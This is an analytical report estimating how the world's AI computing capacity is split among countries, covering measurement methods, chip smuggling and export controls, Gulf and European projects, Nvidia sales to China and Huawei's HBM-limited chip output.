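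The list gives detail that the other methods lack, often including the location, owner and user of each system. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes at least a fifth of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and about 2 percent of the chips that Nvidia designed for China. Among chips that companies have reported, it includes 43 percent of Meta's, 3 percent of those owned by ByteDance (the Chinese owner of TikTok) and none of those owned by Tencent, another large Chinese company.

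Low coverage doesn't distort the national shares if it is equally low everywhere. The authors think it is roughly equal, because the Chinese systems they found make up 10 to 20 percent of a market researcher's estimate for all of China. But differences within that range could still change the shares a lot. If the list covers 20 percent of China's capacity and 10 percent of everyone else's, China's true share is 8 percent instead of the measured 15. If it covers 10 percent of China's and 20 percent of everyone else's, China's true share is 26 percent.

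Chinese sites are hard to document. Official announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or the numerical precision to which a performance figure applies, and some give one total for several campuses. China also stopped submitting systems to the Top500 list in 2022, probably because earlier announcements had led to American sanctions. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) use the same data and treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

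Where owners say nothing about their chips, analysts can estimate a site's capacity from its power. Satellite images show the cooling equipment and electrical substations, and planning documents or company accounts often state the number of megawatts. The estimate is then

H100e = power for computing equipment (MW) × H100e per MW

The second number, H100e per megawatt, depends on the chip generation. An H100 needs about 1,470 watts, including its share of the server and network, so a megawatt supports about 680 of them. A B200, a Blackwell chip, needs about 2,080 watts but has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so a megawatt supports about 1,200 H100e. An analyst who knows the power but not the chip generation can therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

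Epoch AI tested the method on CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips and reports both its power and, in some years, its number of chips. A large data centre in Abilene, Texas, has about 864 H100e per megawatt. Applied to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts at the end of 2025, that ratio gives 734,000 H100e. A more detailed estimate gives 781,000, which is 6 percent more. It starts from the chip counts CoreWeave disclosed up to 2024 and converts the power added in 2025 according to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. Both estimates rely on CoreWeave's reported power, so their agreement is only a partial test of the method. Most sites are harder to estimate because their owners disclose less.

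Site counts are most useful for finding the largest clusters, which matter most for training. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. A national total would not show this difference, because a country's chips can be spread over many small sites.

### Why China's share runs from 5 to 15 percent

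The table puts the three results together.

| Method | Date | What counts as a country's compute | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customers | End of 2025 | Chips its companies own, without smuggled ones | At least 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Customs records | October 2026 | Chips that ended up there since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Known sites | May 2025 | 16-bit speed of the large systems located there | About 75% | 15% |

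Smuggling explains most of the gap between the 5 and 10 percent figures for China's share. Without smuggled chips, China has about 1.05 million H100e, a little over 5 percent of the world's 20 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by the end of 2025, which raises China's total to about 1.7 million and its share to 8.5 percent. The world total doesn't change, because Nvidia had already recorded those sales. Epoch AI's range for smuggling, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, would put China's share between about 7 and 13 percent, so this uncertainty matters more than any other. The rest of the gap could come from Chinese chip designers that the sales data omit, or from error.

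Much of the gap between the 10 and 15 percent estimates of China's share seems to come from the unit. The 15 percent is based on site data measured in 16-bit speed, and by that measure the American systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* are nearly five times as powerful as the Chinese ones. The same systems come to 850,000 H100e in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of almost eight, which would reduce China's share to roughly 10 percent. A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits counts for more in H100e, but many of the Chinese systems apparently use chips with no 8-bit mode.

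After these two corrections, the three estimates all place roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute in China in 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all come from Epoch AI or its collaborators and use some of the same chip data.

The US figures of 71 and 72 percent are close only by coincidence. The first is the share that five companies own, wherever their data centres are. CoreWeave and xAI together own about another 7 percent, so American companies own at least 78 percent of the world's AI compute, some of it in other countries.

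None of the three methods measures how much compute China uses, which requires adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, included them and reached about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026. A parallel estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need for training and for answering users, gave almost the same figure. ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only within an order of magnitude. It also lowered its estimate of the rented share from more than a third of China's compute in April to about a fifth in November, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

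### How fast the total grows

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reports that global AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives the same rate, which comes from a trend fitted to the compute sold each quarter. Epoch AI's October 2026 figures show new capacity growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

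The two rates differ mainly because only the longer trend includes the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold that year. Over three years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies the total by 36, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 16. The lower rate is the better starting point for a forecast because it describes current conditions. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may just have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

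Both rates describe new chips, but if additions grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at that rate too. At 2.5 times a year, the stock a year ago was 1/2.5, or 40 percent, of today's, so chips sold in the past twelve months make up 60 percent of all those ever sold. This is why Epoch AI can ignore worn-out chips without much error, and why a country's share of all chips since 2022 mostly reflects its recent purchases.

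A country's share can also fall quickly while its compute rises. If China's compute grows by half in a year when the world's grows 2.5-fold, its share falls from 10 percent to 6. Something like this seems to have happened. Chinese companies' share of ownership has declined, according to Epoch AI, while the five American hyperscalers' share has risen by eight percentage points in less than two years.

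The site data go back further but are less reliable. In these data, the United States had about 70 percent and China about 20 percent at the start of 2019. China's share then rose to about 40 percent at the start of 2022 and fell to 15 percent by March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that the peak may be an artefact of low coverage, since one large system can move the shares. The fall is weak evidence that the export controls of October 2022 reduced China's share, because the peak may not be real and American companies began their buying surge at almost the same time as the controls.

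### Checking China's official figure

China's government publishes its own total. It reported 788 EFLOP/s (7.88 × 10^20 operations per second) of "intelligent" computing power, meaning AI capacity, at 16-bit precision in June 2025.

At 16 bits an H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, or about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the conversion is

7.88 × 10^20 ÷ 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 796,000

or about 0.8 million H100e. Dividing by the 8-bit speed instead would wrongly give half that.

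If the world's stock doubled about every eight months in 2025 and reached 20 million at the end of the year, it was about 12 million in June. China's official figure would then be about 7 percent of the world's stock, between the shares estimated from ownership and from customs records.

The figure's scope is less clear. It presumably covers foreign and Chinese chips in data centres inside China, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It may also leave out smuggled chips, since their owners have good reason not to report them. The total of 0.8 million H100e fits well with a count that excludes smuggled chips, because Chinese companies' known holdings came to about 1.05 million H100e half a year later, and that much growth in that time is plausible.

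Converting the official figure to H100e may give too high a number. If data-centre operators reported the "sparse" ratings on their chips' datasheets, the true number could be as little as half the converted one. The conversion also overstates chips with no 8-bit mode, which count for only half as much in H100e as their 16-bit speed suggests. But the official figure may also be too low, because local governments may not know of every private data centre. It is useful as a rough check on other estimates, but not reliable enough to use alone as a measure of China's compute.

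### Checking a figure of 40 million for the United States

One published ranking of countries lists the United States at nearly 40 million H100e in 2025. The world had about 20 million at the end of that year, so the figure cannot be a count of working chips.

The likely explanation is in Epoch AI's site data, which include planned sites as well as operating ones. A column marks the status of each site, and Epoch AI leaves planned sites out of its national shares. Someone who adds up every row gets a very different result. Just a dozen American entries marked "planned" come to about 37 million H100e:

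| Planned American sites | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Rumoured Meta campus | 20 |
| Meta, Louisiana | 5.1 |
| Abilene, third phase | 5.1 |
| Nine others | 6.4 |
| Total | 36.6 |

More than half of this total is a single campus that Meta was rumoured to be considering for about 2030. The database lists the project as "unlikely", and the campus's figure of 20 million H100e is a rough guess based on its reported power and completion date. American systems operating in March 2025 totalled 850,000 H100e.

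The total also counts some chips more than once. The second phase at Abilene includes the chips of the first, and the third includes those of the second. A column in the database shows which entry replaces which, so users can keep only the latest. The same problem affects the totals for other countries, particularly the United Arab Emirates, where one campus planned for 2030 also accounts for 20 million H100e.

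Comparing a national figure with the world total quickly catches this kind of error, if both are for the same date. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. The American share of 72 percent would be 36 million, so a US figure that was impossible in 2025 could be roughly right by early 2027.

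## Supply and demand outside the United States and China

Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022, calculated from Epoch AI's customs-based shares for those two. US export controls mostly target China, but nearly every other country buys American-designed chips, so the US government also influences how much compute the Gulf states or Malaysia can get, and on what terms. These countries have announced many times more compute than they have, and much of what they host serves users elsewhere.

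### From an announcement to running chips

An analyst can sort a country's capacity into four stages. A project counts as announced once a company or government has named its size, usually the size planned for the final phase. It counts as financed when someone has committed money to a particular phase, and loan agreements and chip orders can show this. It counts as powered when the grid or on-site generators can supply it, and running only when its chips are doing work for someone. In many countries the chips also need an American export licence, so a site can have money and power but no chips.

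The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* compares systems already running with planned ones, using Epoch AI's incomplete list of known sites. The figures below are in units of 10^18 operations per second at 16 bits.

| | Running, July 2025 | Running and planned, through 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,401 | 40,867 | 29 |
| European Union | 85 | 2,603 | 31 |
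| Rest of the world, without China | 197 | 32,300 | 164 |

Under these plans, the rest of the world would almost catch up with the United States. But about three-fifths of its planned total seems to come from one campus of 20 million H100e in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Without that campus, the ratio falls from 164 to about 63, still twice the US ratio.

Once chips are running, they may serve the host country's own government, companies and developers, or foreign tenants. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes a similar distinction for the whole supply chain, between what a country's companies do and what takes place on its territory. Companies based in Switzerland are active in nine of the positions the report tracks, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam's companies are active in one position, while four are present on its territory.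 Liu and Turobov warn that neither having the companies nor hosting the activity is enough to give a government control.

The same distinction may explain why estimates of the two leaders' combined share differ. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the compute behind frontier AI. Epoch AI's figure, which counts compute by location, is 82 percent. American companies own some of the chips in other countries, which would make the share by control higher than the share by location, though the two figures also rest on different data.

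Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These projects accounted for around 15 percent of its AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI finds that companies own most of them, so government backing doesn't necessarily mean that the government owns the chips.

### The Gulf states

The UAE has announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt of it is Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026* gives an estimate of about 100,000 Nvidia chips for that phase, based on each rack's power draw. At about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, the rate for Blackwell chips, the phase would have about 240,000 H100e.

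Chip deliveries have been much smaller and later than first reported. A preliminary deal in May 2025 would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 chips a year, starting that year. The United States approved licences in 2025 for up to 35,000 chips each for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reported that the first batch reached the UAE in May 2026. The first 200 megawatts had yet to come online at that point.

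| Stage of the UAE's build-out | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Whole campus | 5,000 |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 |
| First phase of Stargate UAE | 200 |
| Power needed for 35,000 Blackwell chips | about 70 |

Counting the whole campus as Emirati compute in 2025 would have overstated the licensed chips about 70-fold. The preliminary deal also assigned only a fifth of the chips to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. If the finished campus follows that split, about 1 of its 5 gigawatts will belong to a local company, which may rent capacity to foreign customers.

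The UAE wants some compute for its own use, mainly to keep health, financial, defence and government data under its own law. Eric Leandri, head of the Abu Dhabi company Aleria, told The National that about 30 percent of the work needs sovereign AI (*UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, 2026). Most of the campus is for selling computing to others, and the Emirati ambassador in Washington has said that it could serve about half the world's population. The UAE also trains the Falcon models, whose weights anyone can download.

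Some Emirati-owned compute is outside the UAE. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026) describes an Aleria expansion that places 8,640 Blackwell Ultra chips in the United States, with plans for 16,000, and 28 racks of the newer Vera Rubin chips in the UAE. At 72 chips a rack, the UAE racks hold about 2,000 chips. Counting by owner would assign all the chips in the expansion to the UAE, while counting by location would assign it only those 2,000.

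HUMAIN, a state-backed Saudi company that develops Arabic-language models, plans to spend more than $100 billion to reach 2,200 megawatts. The 35,000 chips licensed in 2025 would use about 3 percent of that power. In November 2026, Qatar received approval for 300,000 chips. Up to 200,000 are for American-owned data centres, and the rest are for QAI, the state's AI company.

War can also shut down data centres already operating in the Gulf. In March 2026, during the Iran war, strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its zones there.

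### Europe, and what Mistral can train

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, puts Europe's share of world AI compute at roughly 5 percent. It uses a list of known and announced data centres to forecast about 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, with France holding 37 percent of the 2031 total. The forecast assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced, and it may miss unpublished plans.

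These figures are hard to reconcile unless Europe's share is falling. The same forecast puts world capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so a 5 percent share would be 1.5 gigawatts. If world capacity then doubles in a year, as current growth implies, 2 gigawatts would be only about 3 percent of it.

The European Union wants to depend less on American cloud companies. Its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and to help start four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Five would hold about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski give for the American data centre Colossus 2. Europe would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's.

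The French company Mistral is a good test of what this means for training. Mistral said that it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. These match the H100's arithmetic speed, so a run of 100 days at 40 percent utilisation would come to

3,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 10^25 FLOP

or about a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. The length and utilisation are assumptions, but doubling both would still leave a factor of more than ten.

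The size of Europe's chip stock doesn't explain that gap. With 5% of the world's 20 million H100e, Europe had about a million at the end of 2025, and about 145,000 could have matched Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. But Europe's chips are spread over many sites, and most of them have other owners and users. A European developer would need several billion dollars to assemble a cluster on that scale. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion.

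Older measures of computing, such as the number of installed servers, can be misleading. Britain, which Europe 2031 includes in its count although it isn't in the EU, has 2.7 million installed servers, more than Germany or Japan, according to the Japanese bank MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). But most servers have no AI chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the role of all three countries in AI supercomputing as marginal. Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, is based in London, but it belongs to an American company and uses that company's chips.

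### Asian buyers and hosts

South Korea buys compute mainly for its own companies. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips there, most of them to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver, and up to 50,000 for government projects. Developers have also announced data centers of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt. According to MUFG's chart of Epoch AI data, South Korea produced nine notable language models in 2025, compared with six for Europe, two for Britain, 104 for the United States and 62 for China.

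These counts show how many developers are active, but a small model counts as much as a huge one. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* instead adds up the estimated operations used to train the models in Epoch AI's database, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

Japan wants a fallback in case foreign supply fails, and supports selected domestic models while staying part of global supply chains. Japan and the UAE account for more than two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments and companies have disclosed, according to the Center for a New American Security. This share measures money, so it is weak evidence of how many chips are running.

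India has announced three sites with a combined 5 gigawatts. The government wants AI that works in Indian languages, and it supports developers such as Sarvam, whose models are used in health and education. India depends on foreign chips and partly on foreign capital, including Emirati money for a supercomputer.

Compute in Malaysia and Singapore is harder to count because chips are often billed to one country, owned by a company in another and located in a third. Singapore made up 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 by billing address, but shipments to Singapore were under 2 percent, according to Nvidia's annual report, because many customers handle their invoices there. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed keeps its chips in Malaysian data centres. Malaysia hosts far more compute than its own developers need, and some of the servers it imports seem to end up in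 China. Singapore's national programme mostly adapts other developers' open models to Southeast Asian languages, which takes much less compute than training from scratch.

### Countries with no training chips

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports a 2024 study in which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins located the world's public cloud regions, where cloud companies rent out computing, and checked which offered GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes. Only 39 countries had a public cloud region, and only 30 had one with GPUs. The researchers sorted countries into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited only to inference, and a "Compute Desert" with no GPUs. Roughly 165 of the world's 195 or so countries fell into the desert.

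The method counts every region equally, whether it has a few hundred GPUs or 100,000. Countries other than the United States and China had 52 of the regions with GPUs, compared with 49 for those two, but they have about 18 percent of the compute. The study also doesn't cover private clusters or government supercomputers, so a country in the "desert" may have some GPUs that the public can't rent.

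The number of countries with AI data centres had barely changed a year later, when the same Oxford researchers counted 32 in figures published by The New York Times in June 2025. The Gulf deals have since added a lot of compute, but to countries that were already attracting investment. A bigger change for the poorest countries is that developers now release small open-weight models that run on ordinary servers. Governments there can adapt these models to local needs, though they still can't train a large one.

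### Licences, conditions and changing rules

The United States influences third countries mainly by attaching conditions to chip exports. Its November 2025 approval of exports to the UAE required security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of safeguards under joint oversight. The UAE also accepted limits on its cooperation with China. These conditions give American officials a say in who may use data centres owned by Emirati companies.

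Export terms also change quickly. Until 2025 the United States blocked most large chip exports to the Gulf because it feared the chips would be diverted to China. The AI Diffusion Rule's ceilings for most countries never took effect. In July 2026 a rule let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that date they must apply to BIS for a licence unless they have become American companies, a condition the rule doesn't define. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power changes licensing for Southeast Asia, Brazil and the UAE again.

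An analyst should forecast compute in countries that need export licences for chips both with and without the licences, and give both totals. Suppose a site will have 200 megawatts of chips if its licence arrives and none if it doesn't, and each outcome is equally likely. The average, 100 megawatts, is useful when adding up many countries, but it is not a possible outcome for this site.

### The June 2026 restriction on models

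On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department extended this uncertainty from chips to models. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. The department apparently acted because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed the model's hacking abilities.

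Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the affected models off for everyone, including customers who used them through the large cloud platforms. On 26 June a further letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Legal commentators called the episode the first use of export controls against access to a running model.

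The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the episode shows countries need AI capacity under their own control. But more data centres would not have kept Fable available in Paris or Tokyo, because the restriction applied to the model wherever it ran. National compute protects a country from losing access in this way only if the country also has a model it can run without the developer's help.

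Open-weight models offer that at a modest price. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips could just hold one copy. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $400,000, not counting the servers and the extra memory required for users' conversations. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national service running such models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

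The fallback is weaker in cybersecurity, where governments may need it most. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, and it gained full control of the target program in none of them. The best closed models did so in an average of 20. The US government has also reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights.

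Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts a meaningful share of the world's compute. The Gulf's experience so far provides little support for this, since the UAE had to accept American conditions to get its chips. The argument would be stronger for a region whose data centres American developers couldn't easily replace, but Europe probably isn't one yet, with 3 to 5 percent of the world's compute.

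## China's legal imports and its own chip production

Apart from smuggling, China gets AI chips for its data centres by buying them legally or making them. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated legal purchases at about 460,000 H100e and Chinese-designed chips at about 904,000. Legal sales nearly stopped in the spring of 2025, and since the end of that year Beijing has held them back more than Washington has. Domestic output is growing, but it has so far relied heavily on foreign parts.

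### What Nvidia and AMD sold

The table shows ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases, which relies on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Main period of sale | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
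| AMD MI308X | From 2024 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

The true total is probably between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, because Nvidia sold it worldwide and analysts have to guess how many went to China. By contrast, Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 only for China. Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s totaling 155,000 H100e in about a year, before BIS closed the gap in its 2022 rule.

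Revenue gives a check on the H20 figure. Suppose Nvidia earned about $18 billion from H20s in China, at $12,000 each. Press reports put the price between $12,000 and $15,000. Then

$18 billion ÷ $12,000 = 1.5 million chips

1.5 million × 0.15 = 225,000 H100e

which matches the table. At $15,000 a chip the result would be 1.2 million chips and 180,000 H100e. The $18 billion is plausible too. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion from one quarter to the next in 2025, after the US government began to require a licence. Five quarters at that rate would bring in $20 billion, and sales in early 2024 were presumably lower. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI also works from Nvidia's revenue and an estimated price.

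By memory bandwidth, which H100e ignores, 1.5 million H20s equal about 1.8 million H100s.

### The H200 and Beijing's limits

Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. The United States then promised licences, but China refused to let some of the chips in. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire called this refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That explanation looks weaker now, because China still restricts imports of the much faster H200, which the United States has allowed to be sold there since January 2026.

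A wish to depend less on American technology explains the policy better. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that Chinese officials told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. This reserves imports for training, which Chinese chips do worst, and leaves the rest of the market to Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

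Reported figures for the H200 differ enormously because they describe different stages of a sale:

| Stage | H200s |
|---|---|
| Purchases that Beijing had reportedly approved, early 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| Total that Beijing might approve, reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

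The first figure comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China for the US House of Representatives. That figure was out of date within months. In July 2026 a US official called H200 exports to China minimal. Deliveries have picked up a little since then. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* lists ByteDance and Tencent among the recipients, but reports that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them.

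Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but told investors on 17 November that it was "no longer shipping" them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of sales to China, had lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. He returned on 23 November, but The Straits Times expects his return to help Chinese buyers little (*Jensen Huang is back*).

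Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers the whole Hopper family. Even if all of it came from H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, that would be only 80,000 chips. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion at that price. Nvidia may have sold some of them in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sold, or the two unnamed people who gave CNA the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

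A count of working compute should include only the chips that companies have received, probably some tens of thousands of H100e. The Hong Kong stock should be listed separately. If Beijing released it, China would gain more compute than from all its legal purchases since 2020. H200 prices on the mainland reflect strong demand. A server with eight H200s sold for more than $900,000 in late October, about three times the price a year earlier.

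Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card is less powerful but may matter more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these cards, according to CNA. If the card's TPP is below 4,800, each is worth at most 0.3 H100e, and 3 million would equal at most 900,000 H100e. These are only orders, and Beijing could hold the cards back as it did the H200s.

### How to estimate domestic output

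Customs records don't cover chips made at home, and Huawei doesn't publish its output. The alternative is to count the parts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks logic wafers, advanced packaging and HBM, and explains that a count of finished chips can't show which of them is scarce. A wafer is the silicon disc, 300 millimetres across, on which a factory prints many dies at once. Output is roughly

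chips = packaging yield × the smallest of:

- good logic dies ÷ dies per chip
- packages the assembly lines can handle
- gigabytes of usable HBM ÷ gigabytes per chip

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million logic dies that year, enough for 750,000 two-die chips. It expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

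Counting good logic dies takes two steps. For a die of area *A* square millimetres, a wafer holds about

70,686 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A)

dies. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second removes the incomplete dies at the edge. The yield, or share that works, is then roughly

yield = e^(−A × D)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield, which implies a *D* of 0.0026. At the same defect rate, the formulas give these results for two generations of Huawei's Ascend:

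| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die (mm²) | 665 | 400 |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| H100e per wafer | 5 | 13 |

The 950 is slower than the 910C, and McGuire reads this as a sign that Huawei is struggling to make advanced chips in China. Judging by the table, Huawei might choose the 950 anyway because, with defects at this level, a wafer of 950s gives more than twice the compute of a wafer of 910Cs.

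The 70 percent yield is only an illustration, because SMIC doesn't publish its yields. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50 percent at SMIC and of 90 percent at TSMC for 7-nanometre chips.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI assumes that memory limits Huawei's output, so it estimates each supply of memory and works out how many chips it could support.

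Foreign HBM that Chinese firms bought before the controls of December 2024 is the easiest supply to follow. They had about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei:

13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 = 166 million GB

From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. One package in five failed in assembly, which wasted its memory:

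(300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB

The 45 million gigabytes of HBM left in the stockpile at the start of 2026 would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses. Epoch AI adds 150,000 to that, because HBM smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save part of the stockpile.

The second supply is Chinese HBM, mostly from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, with a little from a smaller firm, XMC. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate at the end of the year and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together these adjustments cut the estimate to a quarter of what 30,000 wafers a month would yield over a full year. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which would be enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with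 96 gigabytes each, or 160,000 with 144 gigabytes each.

The 950PRs, the other half of the year's chips, seem to use no HBM. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of them. A photograph suggests that they use memory similar to LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower than HBM and which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese LPDDR or similar | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
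| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 867,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei is 880,000 H100e, which differs slightly because of rounding and the exact chip ratings. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e. On these figures, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about 15 percent of the compute, so its total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, it is 6 percent.

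Some rows are much more reliable than others. The figure for smuggled HBM is estimated from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue, converted to memory at $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. The 950PR figure is based on planned shipments. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but that is also a plan.

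### Why memory is the bottleneck

An HBM stack consists of eight or more memory dies, thinned and joined by thousands of vertical connections. One bad die or joint can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeds 95 percent of the time, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 54 percent of twelve-layer ones. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is mostly making eight-layer stacks, so it assumes the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. The House committee said in 2026 that CXMT had not reached mass production of HBM, so the 240,000 figure depends on CXMT increasing production rapidly during the year.

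Packaging is less of a constraint, since Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades.

Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 120,000 H100e in 2026, while Nvidia could make nearly 200 times as much. Epoch AI attributes this gap to two factors: Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Most of the gap therefore comes from the quantity of memory.

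Those 240,000 chips together have as much memory bandwidth as about 290,000 H100s. The H20s that China had legally bought by April 2025 have six times that total.

### SMIC and the equipment controls

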